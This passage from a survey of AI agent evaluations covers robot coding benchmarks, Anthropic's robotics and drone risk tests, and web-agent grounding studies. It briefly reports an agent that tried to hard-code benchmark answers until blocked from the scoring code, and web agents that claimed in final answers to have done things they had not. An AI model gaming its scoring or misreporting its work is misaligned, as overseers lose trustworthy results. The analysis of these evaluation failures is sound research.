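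| Task | CaP-Agent0, up to six turns | RHO, finished program |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 97% | 98% |
| Stack two cubes | 98% | 98% |
| Re-stack cubes | 89% | 54% |
| Wipe a spill | 100% | 100% |
| Insert a peg | 0% | 1% |
| Lift with two arms | 74% | 53% |
| Hand over between arms | 20% | 86% |
| Average | 68.3% | 70.0% |

In CaP-Bench, S4 measures whether a model can write a working program for a task on the first attempt. RHO's program was developed over 200 rounds on the same seven tasks, at a cost of about $2,800. It is better compared with the human scripts, which people also debugged at length and which averaged 88.5%. When Elmaaroufi and colleagues gave coding agents the same tools but just one long session to solve all seven tasks, their programs scored between 13% and 30%.

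RHO shows little sign of having memorised particular trials. It practised on ten of the 100 trials for each task and succeeded on 70% of those, the same rate as on the full set. Earlier versions did try to hard-code answers, and the researchers had to block the agent's access to the scoring code.

The effect of practice is easier to see on LIBERO-PRO. After practising on standard LIBERO, RHO scored 45.0%, compared with 18% for CaP-Agent0. But RHO did worse than CaP-Agent0 (12% against 22%) on one set of tasks, in which the robot puts groceries in a basket and the groceries have been moved. In about three quarters of RHO's failures on these tasks, a check the agent had written during development reported that an empty gripper was holding the object.

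### Newer models on the same tests

*CaPtain* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) collects LIBERO-PRO scores from many teams and records some of the help used to get each one. The table shows a selection of these scores, all on the same three groups of tasks.

| System | What it had during the test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| CaP-Agent0 | Three frontier models, low-level primitives | 18.2% |
| SPARK | Open 27-billion-parameter model, exact depth, primitives developed on LIBERO-PRO | 66.8% |
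| WAA | Gemini 3.7 Flash, with simulator state or a success signal | 75.6% |
| K1 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, with simulator state or a success signal | 77.2% |
| CaPtain-4B | Small open model, low-level primitives, cameras | 78.5% |
| OpenRUA | Claude Opus 5, no learned robot policy | 91.8% |

On a plain leaderboard, K1 and CaPtain-4B would look about equal. CaPtain-4B's result is more useful for a real robot because it depends only on cameras and measurements the robot can make. Fan and colleagues trained CaPtain-4B with exact simulator state, as in CaP-RL, but removed that state for the test. They also report a stricter score of 71.5%, which counts a success only if the robot declares that it has finished. In the remaining successes, the objects ended up in the right place but the robot didn't stop by itself.

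CaPtain-4B was also tested on some of the CaP-Bench tasks, where the scaffold and the time limit lowered its scores. It scored 75.0% on lifting and stacking cubes under the usual time limit and 97.5% with more time. It couldn't wipe up the spill because its movement functions stop the arm when it meets resistance, and wiping requires steady pressure.

The best scores have since risen much further. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 786 of 800 LIBERO-PRO trials (98.25%) with basic commands for moving the hand, turning the wrist and working the gripper. The model did not receive object positions, but it did use in-context learning from material in its prompt. If that material included examples from the test tasks, they would count as help for a claim about new tasks. Even so, the finding that models struggle without high-level primitives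 applied to the models of late 2025 and no longer holds for simple pick-and-place tasks.

Many current systems combine a language model with a learned robot policy that it can call like any other primitive. In *Harness VLA* (2026), one such system scored 72.1% on LIBERO-PRO with GPT-5.5 and 92.6% with GPT-6 Astra, so the language model contributes a lot. The surrounding code adds more when the policy does poorly alone. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) found that code written by Claude Opus raised success from 23.6% to 97.5% when objects had moved, but made almost no difference on standard LIBERO, where the policy already scored 97.2%.

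The choice of primitives may still matter on harder tasks. On RoboDojo, a benchmark for two-armed robots, Fan and colleagues list a 22.5% success rate for an agent that uses GPT-6 Astra directly as the robot's controller. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports 51.6% for the same model with a handful of geometric primitives and no privileged information. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the primitives may account for only part of the difference.

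## Frontier models controlling robots and drones in risk tests

AI developers also test robot control for safety reasons, to find out how soon a general-purpose model could operate a machine with little human help. These evaluators have reason to worry about scaffolding that helps the model too much, which inflates the score and causes a false alarm, or too little, which deflates the score and delays a warning.

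In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) connected twelve language models to a range of robots for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities. The same year, Anthropic and Andon Labs reported results from Drone-Bench, which covers a small surveillance mission to find a particular person in an office and follow them with a drone. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built and ran the benchmark.

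### From motor torques to pretrained policies

The robots in *Claude plays robotics* ranged from a simulated pendulum to a real Unitree Go2, which has four legs and 12 joints. The models controlled them through four interfaces, each of which left a different part of the job to other software.

| Interface | What the model does | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Chooses each low-level action, such as a motor torque | A simulator that usually waits for it |
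| Code control | Writes a Python controller | Fast execution of the finished program |
| Reinforcement learning | Designs the reward, network and training schedule | Training software, a GPU and up to four hours |
| Policy control | Steers a pretrained policy or corrects its proposals | A neural network that already knows how to move the robot |

When controlling the robot directly, Claude Opus 4.6 could keep a simulated Go2 balanced but couldn't make it stand up. With Python controllers, Opus 4.6 and two newer Claude models kept it balanced for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stability. No model got a humanoid with 29 joints to stand up from the floor. But with a pretrained gait, models could steer the Go2 through simple environments.

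A composite score averages most of these results. Claude Mythos Preview scored highest, at 0.389, and Claude Opus 4 lowest, at 0.115. The composite is useful for tracking progress between models, but because it combines results from torque control and ready-made policies, it doesn't show how well a model would control any robot that someone would build.

### Pausing the simulator

A legged robot falls over unless something corrects its joints many times a second. Berman and colleagues put the requirement at about 83 decisions a second. Without extended reasoning, the models managed 0.2 to 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers therefore stopped the simulator's clock while the model chose each action. They describe the result as an approximate upper bound and expect models to get faster.

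Pausing makes sense for a forecast, because without it nearly every model would fail for the same reason and the test wouldn't show how they differ. But the direct-control scores are very weak evidence about what a model could do with a legged robot today. The code-control scores are stronger evidence, because a finished controller can run at full speed without calling the model.

The researchers also reset the robot after each balancing attempt, and only a few models balanced it robustly on the first try. Opus 4.6 never got the Go2 to its feet when the starting positions included lying on its back.

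Later work shows how much inference time can be hidden by pausing a simulation while the model plans. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) had GPT-6 Astra plan the movements of a simulated humanoid, which a pretrained controller then carried out. Thirty seconds of movement took 250 model calls averaging almost 40 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours. A specialised planner took about 0.08 seconds per plan and got the robot to the goal in 13 seconds. Astra failed to reach the goal in all five attempts, so slow inference can't have been its only problem.

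An arm bolted to a table doesn't fall over while waiting for the model's output, so slow inference mostly adds waiting time. Berman and colleagues left the simulator running in their arm tests. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, Kim, Trevithick and colleagues (2026) ran Astra on a real robot, where its successful attempts at folding a cloth took 31 minutes on average. When they had Astra instruct a small, fast policy that they had trained on 40 demonstrations of each task, the average fell to 16 minutes and the success rate stayed at 55%.

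### Large blue crosses and coloured circles

Berman and colleagues tested navigation on eleven tasks using the Go2 with its pretrained gait. The model chose the robot's speed and direction, and in most tasks it received pictures from a forward-facing camera. Many of the targets were conspicuous. In one task the robot had to walk to a table marked with a large blue X, 25 feet away. In others it had to visit coloured circles in a set order, follow coloured waypoints or search for a red sphere.

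A blue X makes the table very easy to recognise, though the agent still has to look for it. A robot fetching a particular wrench from a workshop has no such marker to help it. Even with these markers and the gait, the best result was 54 out of 100, from Mythos Preview at its highest reasoning setting.

The researchers repeated the blue X task with a real Go2. The most common failure was stopping more than a metre short of the table, which a marker can't prevent. Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table reflected in a glass door and sent the robot towards the door until someone stopped it.

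On the same robot, no model completed a loop of the office corridors, whatever harness or extra help the researchers tried. The loop has no blue X at the end, but it is also longer and requires more memory than the first task, so comparing the two can't show how much the marker helped. Repeating the first task with an unmarked table would have been a better test.

### Which perception aids helped

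The researchers did run removal tests on several aids to perception.

| Aid | Robot | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor that reports the object and distance at a chosen point | Arm | Large gain for every model; Mythos Preview rose from 6% to 32% |
| Compass heading, in degrees | Go2 | Gain in every configuration |
| Camera behind and above the robot, in place of the forward view | Go2 | Opus 4.6 down 3.6 points, Opus 4.7 up 5.8, Mythos Preview up 10.7 |
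| Depth map | Both | Roughly neutral; slightly harmful to stronger models on the Go2 |
| Labelled outlines of objects | Arm | Roughly neutral |
| Crosshair in the centre of the image | Go2 | Roughly neutral |

With the cursor, Mythos Preview went from 3 successes to 16, out of 50 trials per condition. The cursor's answers can be exact in a simulator, so some of that gain would probably disappear on a real robot arm.

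The compass is less of a concern because a real robot can estimate its heading with ordinary sensors. The camera behind the robot is harder to justify because a real Go2 has no camera following it. The extra view also widened Mythos Preview's lead, since it helped the newest models while most older ones did no better or slightly worse with it.

The researchers also replaced the images with written descriptions from Gemini 3.1. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, which compensated for their poor vision. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, presumably because they could see details in the images that the text left out.

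Newer work on robot arms suggests why information about distance was so valuable. In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) examined Astra's actions on 12 manipulation benchmarks. Astra stated the aim of each action, and a second copy of Astra judged whether the action had worked. Failed grasps were the most common problem on most of the benchmarks. Three in five failed grasps happened as the gripper closed, often because it was slightly above the object or to one side.

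Du and colleagues classify only 0.2% of failed actions as involving the wrong object, category or order, but the true share is higher by an unknown amount. If the agent says it will press key 7 and does so, they don't count a wrong choice, even when the task called for key 3. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that marking the target would now add almost nothing on a tabletop.

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, measured how much exact distances help Astra on RoboDojo, the benchmark for two-armed robots. Astra scored 39.8 out of 100 without depth images, 42.4 with depth that a vision model estimated from ordinary camera images, and 46.0 with exact depth from the simulator. The RoboDojo leaderboard doesn't accept agents that use simulator depth.

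Each score comes from one run of 111 episodes, so the 3.6-point difference between estimated and exact depth could be chance. Depth images had a clearer effect on grasping. On a subset of 42 episodes, the gripper closed on nothing 41 times without them, 16 times with estimated depth and 17 times with exact depth. The estimates were off by tens of centimetres, but they usually put objects in the right order from near to far, which seems to have been enough. Exact depth, the privileged information in this test, added little over the estimates.

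### Supervising a policy that already knows the task

For the main arm tests, Berman and colleagues used 40 tasks from LIBERO, the set of simulated household tasks that LIBERO-PRO modifies. When the models chose every movement of the hand themselves, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of trials. Mythos Preview had the highest rate, with 11 successes in 200 trials.

In a second version, MolmoAct, a pretrained vision-language-action model, proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Every language model did far better than under direct control but worse than MolmoAct alone. A high score in this version is therefore mostly evidence that MolmoAct is good at LIBERO. Mythos Preview scored below two older Claude models because it overrode MolmoAct's proposals too often.

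To test what the supervisors could add, the researchers wrote three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed by itself. Several models succeeded in some trials, and Mythos Preview succeeded in a substantial share. These successes are better evidence of the supervisor's own contribution, though each model had only 36 trials.

Berman and colleagues argue that a deployed robot would normally come with a competent policy, so testing the language model alone understates the risk. On this view, the pretrained policy is privileged only when the claim is about a robot or task for which nobody has trained a policy.

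By September 2026 the supervisor had become much more useful. The Galbot Team compared Astra alone, π0.5 alone, and Astra supervising π0.5.

| Test | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Astra with π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, ten tasks | 16% | 26% | 48% |
| RoboLab, ten tasks | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| RoboCasa, fifteen tasks | 23% | 33% | 39% |

For RoboDojo, the team used a version of π0.5 trained on the test tasks and took that policy's solo score from published results. RoboLab, which mostly tests picking things up and putting them down, provides no training data for its tasks, and Astra did slightly better there without the policy. The same pattern appears within RoboCasa. Astra alone completed 56% of trials on combinations of skills that weren't in the policy's training, against 36% with the policy's help. With only 25 trials per group, that difference could be due to chance, but like the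 other results, it suggests that a pretrained policy helps most when its training covers the task.

The 0 to 5.5% range for direct control is also out of date. Du and colleagues report that Astra succeeded in 98% of 64 episodes on LIBERO-MAX, which changes LIBERO's scenes to test whether robots can adapt. The harness differs from Anthropic's, so the gain can't all be attributed to the model, but a risk assessment that relied on the July range would be badly wrong.

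### The five parts of Drone-Bench

In Drone-Bench, the agent writes the software that flies the drone rather than choosing each movement. Slow inference matters much less because the finished program runs without waiting for the model. Andon Labs divided the mission into five sub-tasks and reproduced each in software.

| Sub-task | What the agent's program gets | What the program has to do |
|---|---|---|
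| Reconstruct | Videos of the office | Build a 3D model and turn it into a 2D map of obstacles |
| Localise | Video frames with known camera poses | Match the drone's current view to a place on the map |
| Navigate | The obstacle map and a way to localise | Plan a route between rooms and fly it |
| Detect | A photo of the person's face | Draw a box around the person in each frame of video |
| Follow | The boxes | Keep the person in the centre of the view, at a steady distance |

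A camera pose is the camera's position and direction. When the poses are known, the localisation program only has to match the drone's view to labelled pictures. Otherwise, it would also have to work out where each picture was taken, which is much of what makes reconstruction difficult.

Dividing the mission into sub-tasks also helps the agent, because it tells the agent how to approach it. Someone who only asked an agent to find a person would be relying on the agent to plan the search.

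The pass mark for each sub-task is the performance of an algorithm that Andon Labs staff wrote with coding agents. The staff were AI experts but not full-time roboticists, and their five algorithms together completed the mission on a real drone. Anthropic and Andon Labs chose this baseline because few people now write software without AI. It reflects reasonable effort, and experienced drone engineers might beat it easily.

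Andon Labs tested 15 models, the newest of which were Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 performed best. In the best of its ten runs, it matched or beat the baseline on every sub-task except Reconstruct, where it reached about 47% of the baseline. Its average run reached the baseline on three of the five sub-tasks. Average performance lagged about six months behind the best single runs.

The best result matters to an operator with a good simulator, who could generate ten programs, test them all and fly the best one, but an operator who needs the first attempt to work should look at the average. Best-of-ten results also make performance look much more reliable than it is. If each program has a 20% chance of passing, at least one of ten would pass 89% of the time, but four in a row would all pass on the first try only 0.16% of the time.

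### The drone that flew at a wall

When Andon Labs ran Fable 5's software on the real drone, the software detected and followed the person noticeably better than the baseline, but it couldn't get the drone from one room to another. In one flight it mistook a wall for a doorway and steered towards it. Anthropic and Andon Labs blame errors in the reconstruction, which made localisation and navigation worse.

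This fits the stage model's central idea that one failed stage can make the whole task fail. A simple average of Fable 5's best results would be close to 90% of the baseline, even though the drone would be stuck in its starting room. The flight can't test the product rule numerically, because a percentage of the baseline isn't a probability of success.

The flight shows why evaluators can't safely combine results from stages measured separately. In simulation, Fable 5 passed Localise and Navigate despite its poor reconstructions, so its performance on those stages can't have depended on its own map. On the real drone, its performance did depend on that map, so the benchmark scores for the two stages reflect better inputs than the drone had in flight. The move from simulation to a real office may also have hurt performance. Flying the same software with the baseline's map would separate the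 two causes.

Anthropic argues that splitting the mission gives earlier warning. An end-to-end test would have shown repeated failures, then a sudden success once the last missing part worked. The separate scores show four parts already near or above the baseline and one catching up. This is a good argument for a risk test, which is meant to detect a capability before it fully emerges. But it holds only if the other four parts still work when they receive the agent's own reconstruction, so a full flight is still needed to check that.

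It also assumes that the agent needs to reconstruct the office, but newer models may not need to. The Galbot Team gave Astra one forward-facing camera and no map or position data, then asked it to find household objects in simulated homes. It succeeded in 41 of 50 searches on one dataset and 28 of 50 on another, though it often took long detours. An agent that can search like this might find a stationary person without solving Reconstruct. Following a walking person would be harder, because Astra is slow and the simulator waited for each move.

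A model that controls a drone directly must also recognise when it has finished the task. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* describes *DroneCATS*, a benchmark that puts the model in the drone's control loop. Small open models navigated well but often failed to end the task correctly. A test that stops automatically when the drone arrives would hide this weakness.

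Anthropic and Andon Labs list further limits of Drone-Bench. The drone flew slowly in one office with few people around, and they did not test it outdoors or in a crowd. They regard the results as a sign of where the technology is heading and say that assessing operational use would require more varied and realistic tests.

### What direct-control tests still supply

In the newest studies, "direct control" usually means that the model chooses where the robot's hand should go, and other software works out how to move the joints. RoboDojo's official harness gives the model three camera views and the measured position of both arms, and uses a motion planner to carry out its commands, all of which a real robot could have.

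The harness also provides a "task recipe" that explains the task and lists what earns points. Few people who want a table cleared would provide such a list. When Wang and colleagues rewrote the recipes for five tasks to spell out the conditions that the scorer checks, the score on their 42-episode subset rose only from 54.0 to 55.6. They kept the original recipes for their main results and didn't test the agent without a recipe.

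In other ways, the official harness lowered Astra's score. It kept only the images from the last two observations and waited for each movement to finish before giving the model another. Wang and colleagues kept every image and stopped each movement after about 0.8 seconds, which raised the score from 29.7 to 38.0. Adding grip sensors, estimated depth and code to calculate coordinates, and removing a limit on decisions, raised it to 50.3. Most of these changes could be made on a real robot, so the official score understated what Astra could do. However, the simulator paused while the model wrote and ran its code, whereas real objects could keep moving during that time.

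Demonstrations are another common form of help. Kim and colleagues gave Astra five human demonstrations of each task and an hour per attempt on a real robot. It stacked cups in 8 of 10 attempts but closed a lid in only 2. Those counts rose to 10 and 5 when they added short clips of a person correcting small errors. All of these scores are for tasks that someone had already demonstrated. *VICTR* (2026) describes a pilot study that ran Astra with ten demonstrations and with none, and concludes that robot-specific policies are still better at physical execution.

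The Galbot Team's humanoid tests gave Astra more help. Astra received privileged information about the simulator's state and each task's layout, and pretrained controllers moved the body. It beat the best of three published learning methods on 13 of 30 tasks. The result reflects the whole system, including this help, and a camera-equipped humanoid in an unfamiliar building would have much less information.

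Du and colleagues gave Astra no demonstrations, and its success rate ranged from 98% on two simulated benchmarks to 7% on a set of desk tasks with real robot arms. The tasks differ too much for these rates to measure the sim-to-real gap. About half of the successful episodes included at least one failed action, so the agent relied heavily on retrying.

In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested models on a real two-armed robot. Their software gives the model operating instructions, movement commands and a way to declare that it has finished or given up. It also blocks commands outside the robot's limits and returns the arms to their starting position between trials. On four tasks, Astra outscored GPT-5.6 Sol by 33 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5 outscored Opus 5 by 24. Since the models had the same setup, these differences are fairly good evidence of progress, even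 if the scores would change with less help.

The same study measured whether models refuse dangerous instructions. Four of the six models usually refused to stab a baby doll, but no model refused more than 5% of the time when told to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster or a lithium power bank in water. The option to give up and state a reason may have made refusal easier than it would be in a cruder setup. Someone who wanted to misuse a robot could also leave out the limits on movement. In an earlier test that Leet and colleagues cite, unsafe movements by an Astra-controlled robot damaged the hardware.

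## Web agents given the page's structure and marked elements

At each step of a task, a web agent has to decide what to do and then find the right item on the page. For example, an agent asked to rent a truck at the lowest rate might decide to click the "Find Your Truck" button, and then has to work out which item is that button. Researchers call this second step "grounding", and an agent can fail at it even when it has chosen the right action.

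Grounding is hard because web pages are crowded. In Mind2Web, a dataset of more than 2,000 recorded tasks on 137 websites, the average page has roughly 500 to 600 elements, such as buttons, links and text fields. Some have no text of their own, and others look identical.

Tests can make grounding easier in several ways.

| Aid | What the agent gets | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlist | The elements that a smaller model ranks as most likely | Pick one, or answer that none fits |
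| Numbered boxes | A screenshot with a numbered box around each candidate | Give the right number |
| Accessibility tree | A text list of the page's elements and their names, of the kind screen readers use | Pick an element from the list |
| Human grounding | A person who carries out the action the agent describes | Describe the action clearly |

The shortlist, the boxes and the tree narrow the search without showing which element is right, so they reveal less than a marked target does. A person who clicks for the agent acts as an oracle for grounding, because they find the right element on its behalf.

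### SeeAct and the human who clicked

Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, measured how much this oracle helped their agent, SeeAct. SeeAct used GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision model, to look at a screenshot and describe the next action in words. The researchers compared four ways of turning that description into a click. The table shows the percentage of steps SeeAct got right on recorded Mind2Web tasks, with 30 tasks in each column.

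| Grounding method | New tasks | New websites | New types of website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software searches the page for the text and type of element described | 16.1 | 12.1 | 19.0 |
| Numbered boxes | 20.3 | 13.9 | 23.7 |
| Shortlist in text form | 39.1 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| Human grounding | 61.9 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

The shortlist held the 50 elements that a smaller model ranked highest. Grounding with this shortlist was the best automatic method, but human grounding beat it by roughly 20 to 30 percentage points.

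On 90 tasks on live websites, SeeAct completed 51.1% with human grounding and 37.8% with the shortlist. The difference is only 12 tasks, so its exact size is uncertain. The paper's title and abstract both state that the higher figure depends on grounding, but quoting 51.1% alone overstates what the agent could do by itself by about a third. The higher figure would suit a product that tells a person what to click, because the person would also do the grounding in real use.

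The annotators identified the element GPT-4V meant but did not correct its plan. They may still have added some common sense, since a person can often guess which of two "Search" buttons a vague description refers to. The gap between human grounding and the shortlist was wider on longer tasks, probably because a wrong click also spoils later steps.

### Why the numbered boxes failed

Numbered boxes had worked well on ordinary photographs, but on web pages they did only slightly better than a text search. Zheng and colleagues examined 100 steps in which GPT-4V had described the right action but chosen the wrong element. In 54% of these, the target had no box or no label, and GPT-4V made up a label when it should have answered that none applied. In the other 46%, it found the right box but gave the wrong number.

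The scaffold probably caused some of the missing boxes. SeeAct drew boxes only around shortlisted elements, so if the smaller model left out the right button, GPT-4V had no correct number to give. *VisualWebArena* (2024), a benchmark of web tasks that involve images, avoids this problem with a script that draws a numbered box around every element the agent can interact with. It also gives the agent captions for the page's images, written by a separate model, which further help it with perception.

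### Scoring against one recorded path

The step results come from an offline test. The agent works with saved copies of web pages, and the scorer compares its choices with those of a person who did the task earlier. If the agent makes a mistake at step three, the test marks that step wrong and then shows the agent the page that follows the correct choice. The agent never has to notice a mistake or recover from the wrong page. This correction is privileged help when the results are used to make claims about live use, even though the agent gets no extra tool or hint.

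Offline scoring can also understate an agent's ability, because it accepts only the recorded route. Someone looking for a cheap black jacket can filter by colour and price in either order, but the scorer would mark one order wrong.

With human grounding, SeeAct got about 63% of steps right. If each step succeeded independently at that rate, it would complete a six-step task about 6% of the time (0.63⁶). Offline, it completed 13.3% of the 90 tasks without a marked error, and on the live sites it completed 51.1%. Many of the steps marked wrong must have been harmless or easy to correct.

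The offline test also ranked the agents in the wrong order. FLAN-T5-XL, a small language model the researchers had trained on Mind2Web, beat SeeAct with the shortlist on all three groups of recorded tasks. On the group of new tasks, it got 53.5% of steps right, compared with SeeAct's 40.2%. But on live sites, it completed 8.9% of tasks, while SeeAct completed 37.8%. Training on recorded paths had probably taught the small model to reproduce them, which helps little when a live site differs from the recording.

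### The same desktop tasks with four kinds of input

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison from web pages to a whole computer in *OSWorld*. Their benchmark has 369 tasks on a Linux desktop, involving browsers, spreadsheets, email, image editing and other software. They tested models with an accessibility tree, a screenshot, both, or a screenshot with numbered boxes. The tree gives each element's position and size, so a model with the tree can calculate where to click instead of judging it from an image.

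| Model | Screenshot | Screenshot and tree | Numbered boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 5.3% | 12.2% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 11.2% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.4% | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 5.8% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4% | 4.4% | 6.7% |

The first four models were practically tied with screenshots alone, but with the tree, the two OpenAI models more than doubled their scores and Gemini Pro Vision got worse. GPT-4 scored 12.2% with only the tree, so the screenshot seems to have added very little. People who had not used the software before completed about 72% of the tasks.

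GPT-4V did slightly worse with numbered boxes than with the plain tree. Xie and colleagues suspect this is because a spreadsheet has so many cells that the boxes clutter the image, and because some tasks require the agent to act at an exact point that no box marks.

They argued that agents should eventually work from screenshots alone, even though the best score with only screenshots was less than half the best score with an accessibility tree. Some software has a poor tree, and an agent that sees a computer only through its display can't get one at all. The tree can also run to tens of thousands of tokens.

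### Live websites again

By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses live websites. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) found in *An Illusion of Progress?* that many WebVoyager tasks required little use of the websites. A simple agent that searched Google and opened one of the results solved 51% of 100 sampled tasks. WebVoyager's automatic scorer also often disagreed with human judges, partly because agents claimed in their final answers to have done things they hadn't.

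Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web to replace Mind2Web. It has 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and people judge whether each agent succeeded. When they checked 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web, 47% were no longer possible or had outdated recorded solutions, so an offline score from 2025 partly measured performance on websites that no longer existed.

| Agent | Success on Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|
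| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% |
| Claude 3.7, computer use | 56.3% |
| SeeAct, with GPT-4o | 30.7% |
| Browser Use, with GPT-4o | 30.0% |
| Claude 3.5, computer use | 29.0% |
| Agent-E, with GPT-4o | 28.0% |

Operator and the Claude agents work from screenshots and control a mouse and keyboard, while the three GPT-4o agents select elements from the page's code. The result shows that by 2025 an agent could rank first without the page's structure. It doesn't show that screenshots are the better input, because the agents used different models and had different step limits (25 for the GPT-4o agents and 50 for Claude 3.7).

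Xue and colleagues still gave the agents some help by starting each task at the address of the right website and leaving out sites with strong protection against bots. They also told the agents not to use Google, though a real user would allow it. These choices make sense for measuring how well an agent finds its way around a website, which was their aim. For a claim about an assistant that receives only a request, however, the starting address is privileged help, and the ban on Google removes a tool the assistant would normally have.

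The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later ran Claude Sonnet 4 through two scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web. The model scored 36.7% with SeeAct, at a cost of $246, and 40.0% with Browser Use, at a cost of $1,577. The difference in score is about ten tasks and could be chance.

### Accessibility trees against full HTML

Accessibility trees became popular partly because early language models couldn't read a whole page of HTML, the code that defines a web page. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tree's shorter input was still better. The test used 330 office tasks, such as filtering a list, filling in a form or ordering equipment, on the business software platform ServiceNow. At each step, the input averaged about 6,700 tokens with the tree and 57,000 with HTML, which also included layout information.

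| Model | Tree | HTML | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 55.8% | 73.3% | +17.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | +14.6 |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 49.1% | 57.9% | +8.8 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 39.7% | 32.1% | −7.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning | 46.7% | 38.8% | −7.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning | 46.4% | 27.6% | −18.8 |

The input changes how far apart the models seem. GPT-5.1 beats gpt-oss-20b by 9 points with the tree and by 46 with HTML. A benchmark that gives every model the tree is consistent, but it understates what GPT-5.1 could do in a product that reads HTML.

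Enomoto and colleagues found two likely reasons for the pattern. With HTML, the stronger models less often clicked an overlapping element, perhaps because the layout information shows which element is on top. The weakest models more often named elements that didn't exist, and giving Gemini 2.5 Flash more room to reason largely prevented this mistake.

HTML helped mainly on a few kinds of task. About four fifths of Claude Sonnet 4.6's gain came from filtering lists, so the result may not carry over to websites where filtering matters less. The agents also selected elements by identifier in every condition, so the experiment compares two kinds of structural help and doesn't measure how well the models would click on a screen without either.

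Results on engineering software are also mixed. In *EngiWorld* (2026), adding an accessibility tree to screenshots raised Kimi K3's score, lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's, and barely changed GPT-5.6 Sol's, which went from 29.8 to 29.1. If a model already reads the screen well, the tree may add little besides more text to process.

*ComponentBench* (2026) is designed to separate these effects. It can run the same task in the same harness with a tree and screenshot, with numbered boxes, or with a screenshot alone. It also supports Browser Use, but treats it as a separate reference because each step can include up to four actions. With a 20-step limit, an agent could take 80 actions in Browser Use, compared with 20 in the other conditions, so a higher score might come from the extra actions as well as the page's structure.

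### How much of the grounding gap remains

Screenshots alone are now enough for most short desktop tasks. According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the 2024 benchmark. No model had reached 13% on the original. *OSWorld 2.0* replaces the short tasks with 108 longer ones, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. Every model it tested received screenshots, and the best, Opus 4.8, scored 20.6%. The agents mostly failed because they forgot requirements, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked the user, or didn't check their work, rather than because of trouble with clicking.

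*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct measure. It divided more than 300 desktop tasks into smaller goals and measured how often each kind of action made progress towards one.

| Model | Clicks that made progress | Drags and pointer movements that made progress | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.9% | 75.7% |
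| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1% | 76.8% | 59.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82.7% | 51.6% | 32.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 41.9% | 38.7% | 39.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 28.9% |

For the leading models, only about one click in ten failed to make progress. Some of those clicks must have hit the intended element but been the wrong action, so the share that missed is probably smaller. An AI judge made these estimates, and it was less reliable than human reviewers at recognising progress, so small differences between models mean little.

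MiniMax M3 still grounds very poorly, often missing basic targets such as the button that closes a window. Human grounding would probably raise its score a lot but Opus 4.8's only slightly, as the stage model predicts, because Opus 4.8 is already good at grounding. But accurate clicking is not enough to complete a task. Qwen 3.8 27B clicked about as well as Gemini 3.8 Flash but completed little more than half as many tasks.

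None of these studies repeated SeeAct's human-grounding condition with a current model, so the size of today's gap in completed tasks is unknown. The click results suggest that it is small for the best models on ordinary screens, though dragging is less reliable. Moving targets are still a problem. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, a pop-up drifts across the page, and its close button has moved by the time the agent clicks. A person can close it easily, and an agent that could select the button by its identifier might also succeed, because the browser would look up the button's position at the time of the click.

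### When page structure is privileged

Many browser automation products, such as Browser Use, read the page's code, so this access isn't privileged for a company that will use one of them. But the page's structure isn't always useful, because the quality of an accessibility tree depends on how the website's developers wrote the page. *Region4Web* (2026), which describes a way to condense accessibility trees, warns that trees offer weaker cues on pages with poor markup and on pages that draw their content on a canvas, where a button may be just a patch of pixels. It tested its method on WebArena, a set of replica websites whose trees are consistently good. That consistency helps with controlled comparisons, but it is also privileged help if the claim is about the open web, where tree quality varies.

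Desktop software has the same problem. *OS-Omni* (2026) can provide screenshots or accessibility data, but its main tests use only screenshots because accessibility data is incomplete or missing on some platforms. A firm whose staff use one well-built website can ignore this problem, but a developer who claims that an agent can use any website or program would have to report results separately for sites with poor accessibility data.

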